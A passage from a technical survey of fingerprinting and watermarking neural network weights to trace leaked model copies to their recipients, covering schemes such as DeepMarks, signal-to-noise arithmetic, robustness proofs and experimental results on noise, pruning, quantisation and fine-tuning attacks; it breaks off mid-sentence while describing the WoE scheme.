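# Removing fingerprints from model weights: noise, further training and collusion among copies

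## How a copy of a model is marked and what a leaker wants

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well. This is expensive because it takes data, computing time and expert labour, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, train it further and pass it on.

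Developers give some customers a model's weights, rather than a connection to the model, because those customers have data that must not leave the building or want to adapt the model locally. If every customer receives the same file and it later turns up on a public site, the developer can recognise the model but cannot tell which customer leaked it. To fingerprint the copies, the developer hides a different string of bits (the payload) in the weights of each one before sending it, and records who received which. The developer can then trace a leaked copy to its source, provided that the recipient who leaked it (the leaker) has not first made the mark unreadable.

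### Fingerprints, watermarks and measurements

A fingerprint in the sense just given differs from copy to copy and identifies the recipient, while a watermark is the same in every copy and identifies the owner. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, but many researchers do not. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) calls its per-recipient marks watermarks, while noting that "fingerprint" is the traditional word for them.

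They are reluctant because "fingerprint" can also refer to traits that a model has without anyone hiding a mark in it, such as statistics of certain weight matrices. An investigator measures these traits and compares them with the same traits in a suspect model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for this passive kind and calls every deliberate mark a watermark. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "fingerprint" for both and distinguishes them as "intrinsic" and "invasive". Passive measurement can show that a suspect model descends from a particular original, but not which recipient leaked an unmarked model, because all the recipients started with the same weights.

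A text watermark nudges a language model's choice of words so that a detector can later trace a passage to the model. Some methods train a text watermark into the weights, but Xu and colleagues classify these by purpose, as marks on text. Fei and colleagues store a payload in the weights and recover it from the images the model produces. Their scheme is a fingerprint by the same criterion, because the payload identifies the holder of the copy.

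These distinctions matter when someone claims that a scheme "protects" a model. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which describes a tracing scheme for models trained jointly by several parties, treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities. It cites an earlier scheme, FedZKP, that proves a group's ownership but does not identify a recipient.

### Writing a fingerprint into one layer

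Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) described in *DeepMarks* what they believed to be the first fingerprinting method for neural networks. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full. The method builds on *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* by Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), who hid a watermark in a layer's weights during training and noted that an owner could give each recipient an individual mark. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues published a revised account in 2019, in a conference paper also titled *DeepMarks*.

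The owner starts with the payload. Each recipient j gets a code of v bits, and the owner rewrites every 0 as −1, so that the code becomes a row of plus and minus signs. The owner also draws v secret directions u₁, …, u_v, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. The fingerprint f_j is the sum of these directions, each with the sign that the code gives it. With seven bits, the code 0010111 becomes

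f₁ = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇.

Next the owner needs somewhere to put it. The scheme uses a convolutional layer, which is a bank of small filters that slide across an image. One layer that Uchida and colleagues marked has 64 filters of 576 weights each, and the 2019 paper marks the same layer for a comparison. The owner averages across the filters, which turns 36,864 weights into a list w of 576 numbers. The averaging has a purpose. The order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary, and a leaker could shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without altering a single output. Such a function-preserving rewrite leaves the average where it was. (The protection is partial: a shuffle of the filters one layer earlier still makes the entries of w change places.)

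The owner then draws a secret matrix X of random numbers, with v rows and as many columns as w has entries. The product Xw consists of v weighted sums of the averages. In an ordinary model these sums mean nothing. The owner gives them a meaning by training the finished model a little longer (fine-tuning it) with a second aim added to the first:

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f_j − Xw)

L₀ is the usual penalty for mistakes at the task, MSE is the mean squared difference between the fingerprint and the sums, and γ sets how much the second term counts. In 2018 Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data; the 2019 version uses five. Each step changes the weights slightly, so that Xw moves towards f_j while L₀ keeps the model good at the task.

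The network can meet both aims because it has far more weights than it needs. The experiments used codes of 31 bits, so in the layer described above the fingerprint imposes 31 linear conditions on 576 averages, each taken over 64 weights. That leaves 545 dimensions of the averages free. The fingerprint did not reduce the measured accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, test accuracy was 99.72% with a fingerprint and 99.66% after the same fine-tuning without one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was 92.03% with a fingerprint and 91.99% without. These are easy tasks and small networks, so the result may not carry over to a large language model. The fine-tuning also seems to matter. When Uchida and colleagues instead edited the weights of a trained network directly, without regard to its task, the weakest setting that made every bit readable raised the error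 from 8.04% to 10.57%.

The owner has to repeat the fine-tuning for every recipient. Chen and colleagues found in 2019 that fine-tuning one copy took 2.6% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on MNIST. At those rates, 31 recipients would require about 0.8 to 1.6 times the original training time, which matters when the model is expensive to train. Fei and colleagues avoid this repetition by training once and then generating the marked parameters of each copy from its payload.

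Reading runs the same steps backwards:

1. The owner takes the marked layer of the suspect copy, averages it into a new w and computes Xw, which should lie close to some f_j.
2. The owner multiplies the result with each secret direction in turn. The product with u_i isolates the i-th sign, because all the other directions are at right angles to u_i and contribute zero. For the seven-bit example the products are −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1.
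3. Scores above 0.85 count as 1 and all others as 0, which gives back 0010111.
4. The owner looks the code up in the codebook and finds recipient 1.

The threshold of 0.85 is well above the midpoint of the clean scores, which are −1 for a stored 0 and +1 for a stored 1. A stored 1 is therefore misread after a shift of just over 0.15, while a stored 0 can shift by almost 1.85 and still be read correctly. This asymmetry suits the codes, which treat a bit as 0 wherever colluders (recipients who combine their copies) hold different values.

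The owner keeps the directions, the matrix X, the codebook and the choice of layer secret. X is the main key. A leaker who knows the method can compute w as easily as the owner can, but without X cannot tell which weighted sums of its 576 numbers carry the bits.

### Reading a mark and deciding what it proves

DeepMarks needs the weights of the suspect copy, so it is a white-box method. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues have the suspect send the owner the averaged weights of the marked layer, which assumes that the suspect will cooperate. The owner doesn't need this cooperation if the leaked file can be downloaded from a public site, but the lack of it is a serious problem if the leaker keeps the file private and sells access to the model through a web service. *EmbTracker* (2026), a marking scheme for jointly trained language models, is based on the view that full access to a suspect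 model is often unrealistic.

Black-box reading uses only the model's outputs. The owner usually trains each copy to give unusual answers to a set of secret inputs, called triggers, and later tries those inputs on the suspect model. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues judge that white-box marks hold more bits and are more reliable, and that black-box marks interfere more with the model's ordinary task, since the owner has to change the model's behavior as well as its weights. Fei and colleagues use a milder variant for image generators, in which every image carries the payload and the owner needs no triggers.

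Some payload bits may come out wrong, whichever way the owner reads them, so the owner needs a rule for how many errors to tolerate. The common measure is bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that match. Two unrelated random strings agree on about half their bits, so 50% is no evidence of a match. The owner sets a threshold between 50% and 100%. If it is too high, the owner fails to recognise a real leaker's damaged mark, which is called a missed detection. If it is too low, an innocent recipient's payload passes by luck and the owner makes a false accusation.

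Fei and colleagues distinguish two uses of the threshold. In the first, somebody claims that a particular recipient is responsible, and the owner checks only that recipient's payload. In the second, there is no suspect, so the owner compares the recovered string with every payload on the list and picks the best match above the threshold. Leak investigations will usually be of the second kind, which is more likely to implicate an innocent recipient. If payloads are 32 random bits and at least 28 must agree, an unrelated string will match a given recipient about once in 100,000 tries. With 1,000 recipients on the list, it will match at least one of them about once in 100 tries.

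Because of that arithmetic, the threshold has to rise as the list grows, and a high threshold helps the leaker. Under the rule of 28 in 32, five wrong bits are enough to escape, although the bit accuracy is still 84% and an investigator might reasonably treat it as a lead. DeepMarks is stricter and counts an identification as successful only when the recovered code equals exactly one entry in the codebook. Any two of its 31 codes differ in ten places, so random damage is unlikely to turn one recipient's code into another's. But a single wrong bit counts as a miss, even when the nearest code on the list is the right one.

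Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues handle the trade-off by first choosing the highest probability of accusing an innocent recipient that they will accept, then deriving the threshold from it. An attack that garbles the answers then causes missed detections. This seems the right order for a system whose output is an accusation.

### What the leaker has and what counts as success

By definition, a leaker has the complete weights of at least one marked copy. Leakers differ in what else they have, and results from different experiments mean little unless the reader knows what the attacker had.

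Some leakers hold several copies, which they can average without data and with hardly any computation. They may have conspired with other recipients, or, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out, one party may have signed up under two identities. Some have data of the kind the model learned from, which allows further training and can repair damage done by a cruder attack. Some know the scheme. Chen and colleagues assumed in their 2018 tests that attackers know both the method and the position of the marked layers, although the 2019 paper lists the layers among the owner's secrets. It is safer to assume that attackers know both, because an owner cannot count on a published method staying unknown to the people it targets.

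The leaker never has the secret key. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares removal attacks on watermarks using a formal game in which only the defender knows the key and the hidden message. A leaker can freely test whether the model still works but cannot run the owner's reading procedure, and so has to guess whether the mark is gone. A cautious leaker therefore has reason to do more damage than the minimum, at the risk of spoiling the model.

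Lukas and colleagues count a removal attack as successful when the altered model no longer retains the mark and its utility, meaning how well it does its ordinary work, stays close to that of the original. They require both because random weights would meet the first condition and an unaltered copy would meet the second. As a secondary matter, they consider how much computing the attack takes, since there is no point in an attack that takes as much as training a new model.

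*ChainMarks* (2025), a watermarking scheme, sets a threshold for each condition. The accuracy of the mark must fall below a level that a random key would exceed on an unmarked model with a probability of 1%, and the altered model must keep at least 90% of the marked model's test accuracy. The 90% figure is a convention, and it is lenient towards the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 network above, a fall from 92% to 83% would count as preserving utility. A leaker who hoped to sell the model might find that loss too large, while one who only wanted a rough working copy might accept a larger one.

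The first condition needs restating for fingerprints, because most tests of removal come from work on owners' watermarks, which fail when nobody can show whose model it is. A fingerprint fails earlier, when it no longer identifies which recipient leaked the copy. The leaker needs only to stay anonymous among the recipients, so removal can succeed even if everyone can see whose model it is and that somebody has tampered with a mark in it.

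A damaged fingerprint can also implicate an innocent customer, which is worse than identifying no one. Fei and colleagues warn that a copy combined from several others may either match no registered payload or point to a recipient who took no part. In the second case, the leaker goes free and the owner's own evidence is used against the wrong customer.

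## What calculation and proof say about noise and further training

A leaker who has one copy but not the owner's key can still try to erase the mark by changing every weight a little. A short calculation shows how large the changes must be for the simplest kind of mark.

Suppose that the owner picks N weights and draws a secret sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, for each of them. The owner adds a·sᵢ to weight i, so that every weight moves by the same small amount a, up or down. The leaker then adds random noise nᵢ with standard deviation σ. To read the mark, the owner subtracts the original weights (which are on file), multiplies each difference by its secret sign and adds up the results:

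T = Σ sᵢ(a·sᵢ + nᵢ) = aN + Σ sᵢnᵢ

A sign times itself is always 1, so the mark contributes a each time and aN in total. The noise terms are as often negative as positive and largely cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation σ√N. The mark therefore lifts the score above zero by

aN / (σ√N) = a√N / σ

standard deviations.

With N = 1,000,000, a = 0.001 and σ = 0.02, the noise in any single weight is 20 times as large as the mark, so the owner can learn almost nothing from that weight alone. Over the million weights, the score is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.02 = 50 standard deviations. Even a score of 6 would occur by chance only about once in a billion tries. To reduce the score from 50 to 2, the leaker would need noise with σ = 0.5, 500 times the size of the mark. If the weights are typically around 0.05, that much noise would largely destroy the model.

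How much noise a model tolerates has to be measured by experiment, and this tolerance helps both the owner and a leaker. In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) hide a mark by adding random noise to a language model's weights. They justify this by observing that small random changes often leave the quality of the text intact. A leaker can rely on the same observation when adding noise to remove the mark, but the owner has the key, which makes it possible to detect the combined effect of a million tiny changes.

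### More payload, less margin

The score of 50 comes from using all million weights to answer a single yes-or-no question. If the owner instead divides them among 256 payload bits, each bit gets about 3,906 weights. The square root of 3,906 is 62.5, so each bit scores 0.001 × 62.5 / 0.02, or about 3.1. The owner misreads a bit when noise pushes its score past zero, which happens about 0.09% of the time at a score of 3.1. With 256 bits, about one copy in five would have at least one wrong bit.

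With P payload bits, the score per bit is a√(N/P)/σ, so the noise a leaker needs to cause a given error rate is proportional to 1/√P. Noise of σ = 0.0625 reduces the bit accuracy of the 256-bit payload to 84%, while reducing a one-bit mark to the same accuracy would take σ = 1.

Letting every bit use all the weights does not solve this problem. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) does this for an owner's watermark, using a technique from mobile telephony in which many callers share one frequency band and the receiver separates them by their secret codes. If the total change per weight stays the same, each of the 256 bits gets only a sixteenth of the amplitude and scores 3.1 again. If every bit gets the full amplitude, each scores close to 50, but the combined change to a typical weight is 16 times larger and the model may perform worse. The bits also interfere slightly with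 one another, because random codes are never exactly at right angles.

Pagnotta and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code, which stores two bits for every bit of the message so that the owner can correct some errors. In the example, the 512 stored bits would score about 2.2 each and contain about seven errors, which such a code can normally correct.

An owner with a list of recipients can do better still by giving each of the 256 raw scores the sign that a registered payload predicts and adding them, instead of deciding each bit separately. For the leaker's payload, the sum is back at 50 standard deviations. For a payload that agrees with it on half the bits, the contributions cancel. The payload therefore weakens detection most when the owner reads bit by bit and requires a perfect match, as DeepMarks does. Distinguishing 1,000 recipients takes only ten bits in principle, and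 that method makes no use of the redundancy in the other 246.

All of this assumes that the owner subtracts the original weights. Without them, each weight's own value enters the sum as if it were noise. If the original weights have a spread of τ, the score falls to

a√N / √(σ² + τ²)

With τ = 0.05, the score of 50 falls to 18.6, which is still decisive. But each bit of the 256-bit payload scores only 1.25 even before the leaker alters the weights, so the owner misreads about one bit in ten. A developer investigating a leak will usually have the original weights, but an outside expert checking the accusation may not. DeepMarks avoids the problem because its fine-tuning corrects for the original weights' contribution.

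### Further training as a displacement

Further training changes each weight by some amount dᵢ, and the score becomes aN + Σ sᵢdᵢ. If the changes are unrelated to the secret signs, the second term is typically about √(Σ dᵢ²) in size. Training that changes the weights by a root-mean-square amount of 0.02 therefore disturbs the score about as much as random noise with σ = 0.02. This is true even if the changes don't look random, because the signs are random.

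A much smaller displacement can erase the mark if it opposes the signs. The mark in the example has a length of a√N = 1. The noise had a length of 20 and left a score of 50, but a step of length 1 directly against the mark would bring the score to zero. Whether the mark survives training therefore depends far more on the direction in which the weights move than on how far they move.

Training can find that direction without knowing the signs, because it starts from the marked weights. If the mark makes the model slightly worse on the leaker's data, each training step has a component that reduces the damage, and with it the mark. If the mark has no effect on the model's outputs on that data, nothing in the training pushes against it, but a leaker who knows where the mark is can overwrite it without harming the model. This dilemma is much of the reason it is hard to prove anything about removal.

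Further training can weaken marks that show in a language model's text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, found that these marks fade faster in the kind of text used for the further training. A model trained on mathematics kept much of its mark in news-like text but lost more of it in mathematical text. An owner can respond by choosing better directions in the weights for the mark. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a method for finding directions that strengthen the signal in the text without harming the model, and its mark outlasted GaussMark's in a test with 1,500 steps of further training.

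### What gradient descent leaves alone

A mark would survive further training if it were stored in a property of the weights that training cannot change. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such a property in convolutional filters, in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*.

A filter of 3 × 3 weights slides across a feature map, the grid of numbers that one layer passes to the next. If the map has the same value everywhere, all nine weights are multiplied by the same number, and only their sum affects the output. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then changes all nine by the same amount. The differences between the weights never change, so the owner can store a mark in those differences.

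The theorem expresses this in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform splits a feature map into waves, from a constant level (frequency zero) to rapid alternation, and a related transform does the same for the filter. Tang and colleagues derive how much one training step changes each frequency component of the filter. For a K × K filter, a map M cells high and an input that is constant, the change at vertical frequency u contains the factor

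sin(Kuπ/M) / sin(uπ/M)

which is zero at u = M/K, 2M/K and so on up to (K−1)M/K. The same holds for horizontal frequencies. With a 3 × 3 filter and a 9 × 9 map, the safe frequencies are 3 and 6.

Because real feature maps are not constant, Tang and colleagues put the mark in an extra module that runs beside the main network and receives only the slowest variations of the map. For such an input their result is approximate. They show that the components stay "relative stable" but don't quantify how stable. In preliminary experiments, they trained two small image classifiers on one collection of pictures and fine-tuned them on two others, and every marked component still matched the original to within a strict tolerance. They also prove that the owner can still match up the components after someone multiplies a filter by a constant or reorders the filters.

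The proof covers a leaker who trains the model in the ordinary way and leaves the module as it is, but not one who edits the module. When Tang and colleagues disturbed the module's weights by half their norm, the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places in each of eight combinations of network and dataset. They had to add a defence, which trains the network to put every picture into a meaningless extra class when somebody tampers with the module. With this defence, the same disturbance cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 43.6% in one network and from 92.2% to 72.3% in the other. They tested the defence but did not prove that it deters tampering. The theorem does not rule out a leaker cutting the module out, or overwriting it and then training the rest of the network to recover.

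The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings is titled *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, but the method is an owner's watermark, and the paper still describes the content of the mark as "ownership information". The detector compares the suspect model's filters with those of one source model and reports whether they match. An owner could perhaps give each recipient a different module, but the method as described has no payload and no rule for choosing among recipients.

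### Any change up to a fixed length

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that covers any change to the weights whose length is below a limit, even if the leaker knows the whole scheme.

Their mark is a set of trigger images with prearranged answers. To test a suspect model, the owner makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to the weights of each, measures how many triggers each noisy copy answers as arranged, and takes the median. This result is stable because the noisy copies form a cloud around the suspect's weights, and if a leaker shifts the weights by less than the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap a good deal. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leaker's change is shorter than ε, the new median is at least as high as the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the old results, where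 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ that is the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the noisy copies of the untouched model answer at least half the triggers as arranged, no change shorter than σ can bring the median below half.

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 1, the best certificate guaranteed 100% of the trigger answers for weight changes up to length 0.6, 51% for length 1 and 5% for length 1.2. The method also lowered ordinary test accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning soon exceeds these limits. At the lowest learning rate that Bansal and colleagues tried, the first pass through the data moved the weights by 2.85, so a leaker's fine-tuning would take them outside the certified region after about a third of a pass. At ten times that rate, the first pass moved them by almost 20.

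Better engineering could enlarge the certified region, but not by much, because a certificate of this kind has to hold in every direction and changes in some directions ruin the model. Bansal and colleagues found that a change of length 1.8, chosen to do as much damage as possible, reduced the model to 8.4% accuracy on a ten-class task, which is worse than guessing. A certificate for longer changes would protect the mark in models too damaged to be worth stealing. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further because it avoids those directions. Training with noise did help the mark survive several attacks well beyond its certificate, although the proof does not cover that extra survival. Tang and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they object that such a proof only measures a safe range and does not make the mark itself more robust.

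This is also an owner's watermark. The certificate would apply to one copy with its own triggers, but the owner embeds the mark during the main training, so they would have to repeat that training for every recipient. Bansal and colleagues also assume without proof that an unrelated model will fail on the triggers. To trace a copy, the owner would have to show that every other recipient's copy fails on its triggers too.

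### What a leaker cannot guess

The guarantee closest to the calculation at the start of this section concerns language models. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) mark the biases of the last layer. Each bias is a number that makes one token (a word or word fragment) a little more or less likely. The owner adds a random amount with standard deviation ε to each of the n biases and keeps these amounts as the key. To read the mark from the weights, the owner subtracts the original biases and correlates the difference with the key.

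Their first theorem shows that embedding the mark takes a change of length about ε√n, while removing it takes one of the order of εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second is around 60 times the first, ignoring constants. The signal-to-noise formula gives a similar result. A mark of length a√N disappears under noise only when σ approaches a√N, which makes the noise √N times as long as the mark. The logarithm appears in the theorem because its guarantee holds with overwhelming probability.

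The theorem assumes that a leaker who has seen the marked biases considers the original ones equally likely to lie in any direction from them, with normally distributed distances. Such a leaker can do no better than change the biases at random. The theorem also measures quality by distance from the original weights, so a model far from the original counts as bad. This measure fails for further training, which can move the weights a long way and leave the model as good as before or better.

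Gloaguen and colleagues showed that the premise about what the leaker knows can easily fail. Prominent open language models have no biases in the last layer, so the scheme has to add them. The leaker then knows that the original values were all zero and can switch the added part off. *OpenMarkX* (2025) makes the same objection. The leaker could also learn something about the original from a second, differently marked copy, or from a public base model from which the owner made the marked copies.

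Gloaguen and colleagues also tested further training, with the owner reading the mark from the model's text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts, the owner initially detected 98% of marked ones. After 500 steps of training all the weights on general web text, the owner detected only 24%, and the model had lost no quality by their measure. This result is consistent with the proof, because the part of the proof about reading the mark from text assumes that the leaker changes only the last-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue that a leaker who succeeded with broader changes could learn from them how to succeed with the biases alone, but they leave a formal extension to future work.

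Another result from the same test matters more for leak investigations. Gloaguen and colleagues also trained the model with LoRA, a method that needs less computation and adds small adjustments to certain layers while leaving the rest unchanged. This training did not change the marked biases, but detection from text still fell to 62% after 2,500 steps. An owner who obtained the leaked weights could still have read the full mark from the biases.

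Even without an attack, the proof gives only a weak guarantee of detection at realistic text lengths. Christ and colleagues bound the chance of missing a marked text by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens in the text. At ε = 0.3, the bound is still about 36% at 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses in their experiments had fewer than 100.

Their scheme also identifies the owner. Gloaguen and colleagues assume that a developer of an open model generally releases a single fixed version. But the mathematics also allows the owner to draw a separate key for each recipient, and the removal theorem would then apply to a leaker who has one copy and no other information about the original.

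This work's results on false accusation carry over best to fingerprints. Christ and colleagues prove that a file independent of the key will almost never pass the test. In GaussMark, Block and colleagues give an exact version of this result for text. They correlate the key with the direction the weights would have to move to make a given text more likely, then divide by the length of that direction. If the text is independent of the key, the result follows a standard normal distribution, regardless of who wrote the text or how. A later scheme, *OpenStamp* (2026), reports better resistance to fine-tuning than its competitors but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

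The same argument works for weights. An innocent recipient's key is independent of a file that somebody else leaked, no matter how much noise or training the leaker has applied. With normally distributed keys and a threshold of 6, the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient is about one in a billion, and with 1,000 recipients the chance of accusing any innocent one is at most about one in a million. The owner can calculate these probabilities before sending out any copies, without knowing anything about the attack. The calculation is no longer valid if the leaker also had access to the innocent recipient's copy, because the leaked file may then depend on that recipient's key.

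## Designers' tests of noise, pruning and fine-tuning on one copy

The calculations above show how much disturbance a mark can absorb. To measure how much disturbance changes to a model cause, most designers test their own marked models. They add random noise to the weights, set the smallest weights to zero (pruning), store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or train the model further. Recipients also prune, quantise and further train models for innocent reasons, to fit them onto smaller machines or adapt them to their work. A fingerprint that does not survive these changes cannot be used to identify even a leaker who made them without trying to remove it.

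Three recent schemes read their marks in different ways. *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) edits a language model to give prearranged answers to secret questions, then counts the share of questions that still get the right answer. Fei and colleagues count the payload bits they can read from a generated image. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts the mark in a language model's choice of words and counts the share of texts that pass a detection test, whose threshold flags about 1% of unmarked texts. Because the measures differ, the percentages in the table can be compared within a scheme but not across schemes.

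| Scheme | Model | Change | Mark read before → after | Cost in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five language models | 8-bit quantisation | 100% → 100% of questions | – |
| Li and colleagues | Four of the five | LoRA, three passes over 2,000 web texts | 100% → over 90% of questions | – |
| Fei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | 99.6% → over 90% of bits | – |
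| Fei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | Random reset of the marked module | 99.6% → 50.3% of bits | Image error (FID) rises from 24 to 96 |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE | 4-bit quantisation | 95.3% → 89.5% of texts | 1.1 points of accuracy |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4-bit quantisation | 91.6% → 86.4% of texts | 1.4 points of accuracy |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE | LoRA, 1,000 steps | 95.3% → 60.4% of texts | About 1.1 points of accuracy |
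| te Lintelo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | LoRA, 1,000 steps | 91.6% → 65.5% of texts | About 1.3 points of accuracy |

FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The last two utility figures are estimates from 600 steps of similar training on unmarked copies. A dash means the result has no utility figure.

### Small changes to every weight

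A typical EditMark question asks for five random integers that satisfy an inequality with 89 solutions. There are about 4.98 billion ways to choose and order five of them, slightly more than 2³², so one answer can carry 32 bits. Four questions carry the 128-bit payload that Li and colleagues used in their robustness tests. They write the payload by changing the weights of one layer until the model gives the answers that encode it, which takes about a minute at most. A developer could therefore easily give every recipient a different payload and read it from the model's outputs alone.

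The tests used five marked copies of each model, with four questions per copy. One lost question therefore lowers the success rate by five percentage points, so small differences between results mean little.

Quantisation did the least damage, as the signal-to-noise calculation would suggest. Rounding weights between −0.25 and 0.25 to 256 levels (8 bits) leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0006, and rounding them to 16 levels (4 bits) leaves one of about 0.009. Both are smaller than the noise of 0.02 in the earlier example, which still left a score of 50 standard deviations. Marks in other language models also survived quantisation. The scheme in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) kept a detection rate of 100% at both 8 and 4 bits, except that its multi-user version fell to 84% on the small model Gemma-2B at 4 bits. *From Bits to Beliefs*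 (2026) reports bit accuracy of 97% to 100% on three models at 4 bits.

EditMark lost some answers when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. Li and colleagues reply that this much rounding also seriously harms the model. But te Lintelo and colleagues measured a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, which many leakers would accept. The two studies used different models and rounding methods, so both findings may be right.

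Stronger random noise erased more of EditMark's answers and damaged the models. Li and colleagues cite scores that fell by 31.3% for Baichuan-7B on BLiMP, a test of grammar, 11.2% for LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 5.3% for Qwen-7B on GLUE, a set of language tasks. With pruning, scores on the same tests fell by 27.3%, 5.0% and 4.8%. They conclude that an attacker who removes the mark by either method loses too much of the model's performance.

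This is convincing for Baichuan-7B, whose score on the grammar test fell close to chance, but less so for the other two models. Three of their four losses would leave more than 90% of the original score, the level that *ChainMarks* counts as preserving utility.

Li and colleagues also designed EditMark to withstand noise and pruning. They had noticed that both disturb the inputs of the edited layer in a similar way, roughly following a normal distribution. They therefore add normally distributed noise to those inputs while computing the edit, so that the answers stay correct over a range of inputs. This made the mark substantially more robust to both kinds of damage. It is a sensible way to build a mark, but the tests used the same kinds of damage as the design, so they are weaker evidence of how the mark withstands damage that the designers did not anticipate.

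### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the cheaper kind of further training that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently without changing the file's size. A developer can write fingerprints the same way. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, train a set of such corrections once and merge a different selection into each licensee's copy.

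LoRA can damage a mark even though it trains few values. BA has an entry for every weight in W, so the merged correction can change the entire matrix. As with any other displacement, the effect on the mark depends on the size and direction of the change.

EditMark's answers stayed largely intact through one pass of LoRA training on 2,000 texts from C4, a collection of web pages. After three passes, Qwen-7B lost noticeably more answers than the other four models. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the original edit had changed each model. If they are right, a developer cannot assume a result for one model will hold for another, even with the same scheme and training.

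### Training against the worst nearby weights

Fei and colleagues try to make a fingerprint survive further training by preparing for it when they write the mark. They put the payload in a small module inside the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns an internal representation into a picture. A separate network learns to read the 48 bits from any picture. The training minimises the sum of three penalties:

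L = Lᵢ + L_m + L_reg

Lᵢ measures the loss of picture quality and L_m the errors in reading the fingerprint. L_reg is the fingerprint penalty at the most damaging point near the current weights θ:

L_reg = L_m(θ + δ*)

Here δ* is the change to the weights, within a fixed length ξ, that makes L_m as large as possible. Finding it exactly would take too much computation, so Fei and colleagues approximate it with a single step in the direction in which L_m rises fastest:

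δ* = 0.05 · ∇L_m(θ)

In each round of training, the program computes which small change to the weights would harm the fingerprint most, makes that change temporarily and measures the resulting penalty. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce that penalty and the other two.

An example with a single weight w shows why this helps. Suppose the fingerprint penalty is kw², which is zero at w = 0. A shift of 0.1 raises the penalty to 1 if k = 100, but only to 0.01 if k = 1. Worst-case training favors the shallow valley (k = 1), where later changes to the weights raise the penalty less, whereas ordinary training favors neither because the penalty is zero at the bottom of both.

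Fei and colleagues fine-tuned the marked decoder without the fingerprint penalty, as a recipient adapting the model would. Bit accuracy was still above 90% after 10,000 steps, but about seven percentage points lower without the worst-case term. Three earlier fingerprinting methods for image generators were less robust in the same test. The scheme also did better than its competitors under noise, quantisation and pruning, except when pruning removed half the weights, by which point picture quality had already collapsed.

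The method lacks the kind of guarantee that Bansal and colleagues proved. It tests one direction at a time, and its step length depends on how steeply the penalty rises. Where the penalty is almost flat, the step is very short, so the method can miss a steep rise a little further away. Fei and colleagues found that this simplification works well in practice.

The designers also tried removing the module. This lowered bit accuracy to about 51% but ruined the pictures even more thoroughly than the random reset in the table, because the rest of the decoder had learned to depend on the module. They argue that repairing the damage by fine-tuning would take considerable effort. It may, but the leaker would have to repair only the decoder, which is far less work than training an image generator from scratch.

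Similar training has helped marks in language models. *CLMTracing* (2025) describes user-level marks for models that write computer code. Disturbing the weights during embedding made these marks more resistant to later fine-tuning, and half of them survived in the least robust configuration. *OpenMarkX* also trains its text mark to withstand disturbances of the weights. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the mark's detection rate was 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best competing marks.

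### How quickly a mark in text fades

Designers can train or choose the method for reading the marks of EditMark and of Fei and colleagues. A mark that a developer must detect in ordinary text, without querying the model, tolerates less error. WoE (Watermarking of Experts) is a recent example, and its designers measured how the mark fades as training continues.

It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router in the layer selects a few of them. The developer secretly picks a quarter of the vocabulary as the "green" words and three experts in the later layers, then trains these experts to favour green words. To test a suspect text, the developer runs it through the marked model and notes the positions where the router selects one of the three experts. The test statistic is

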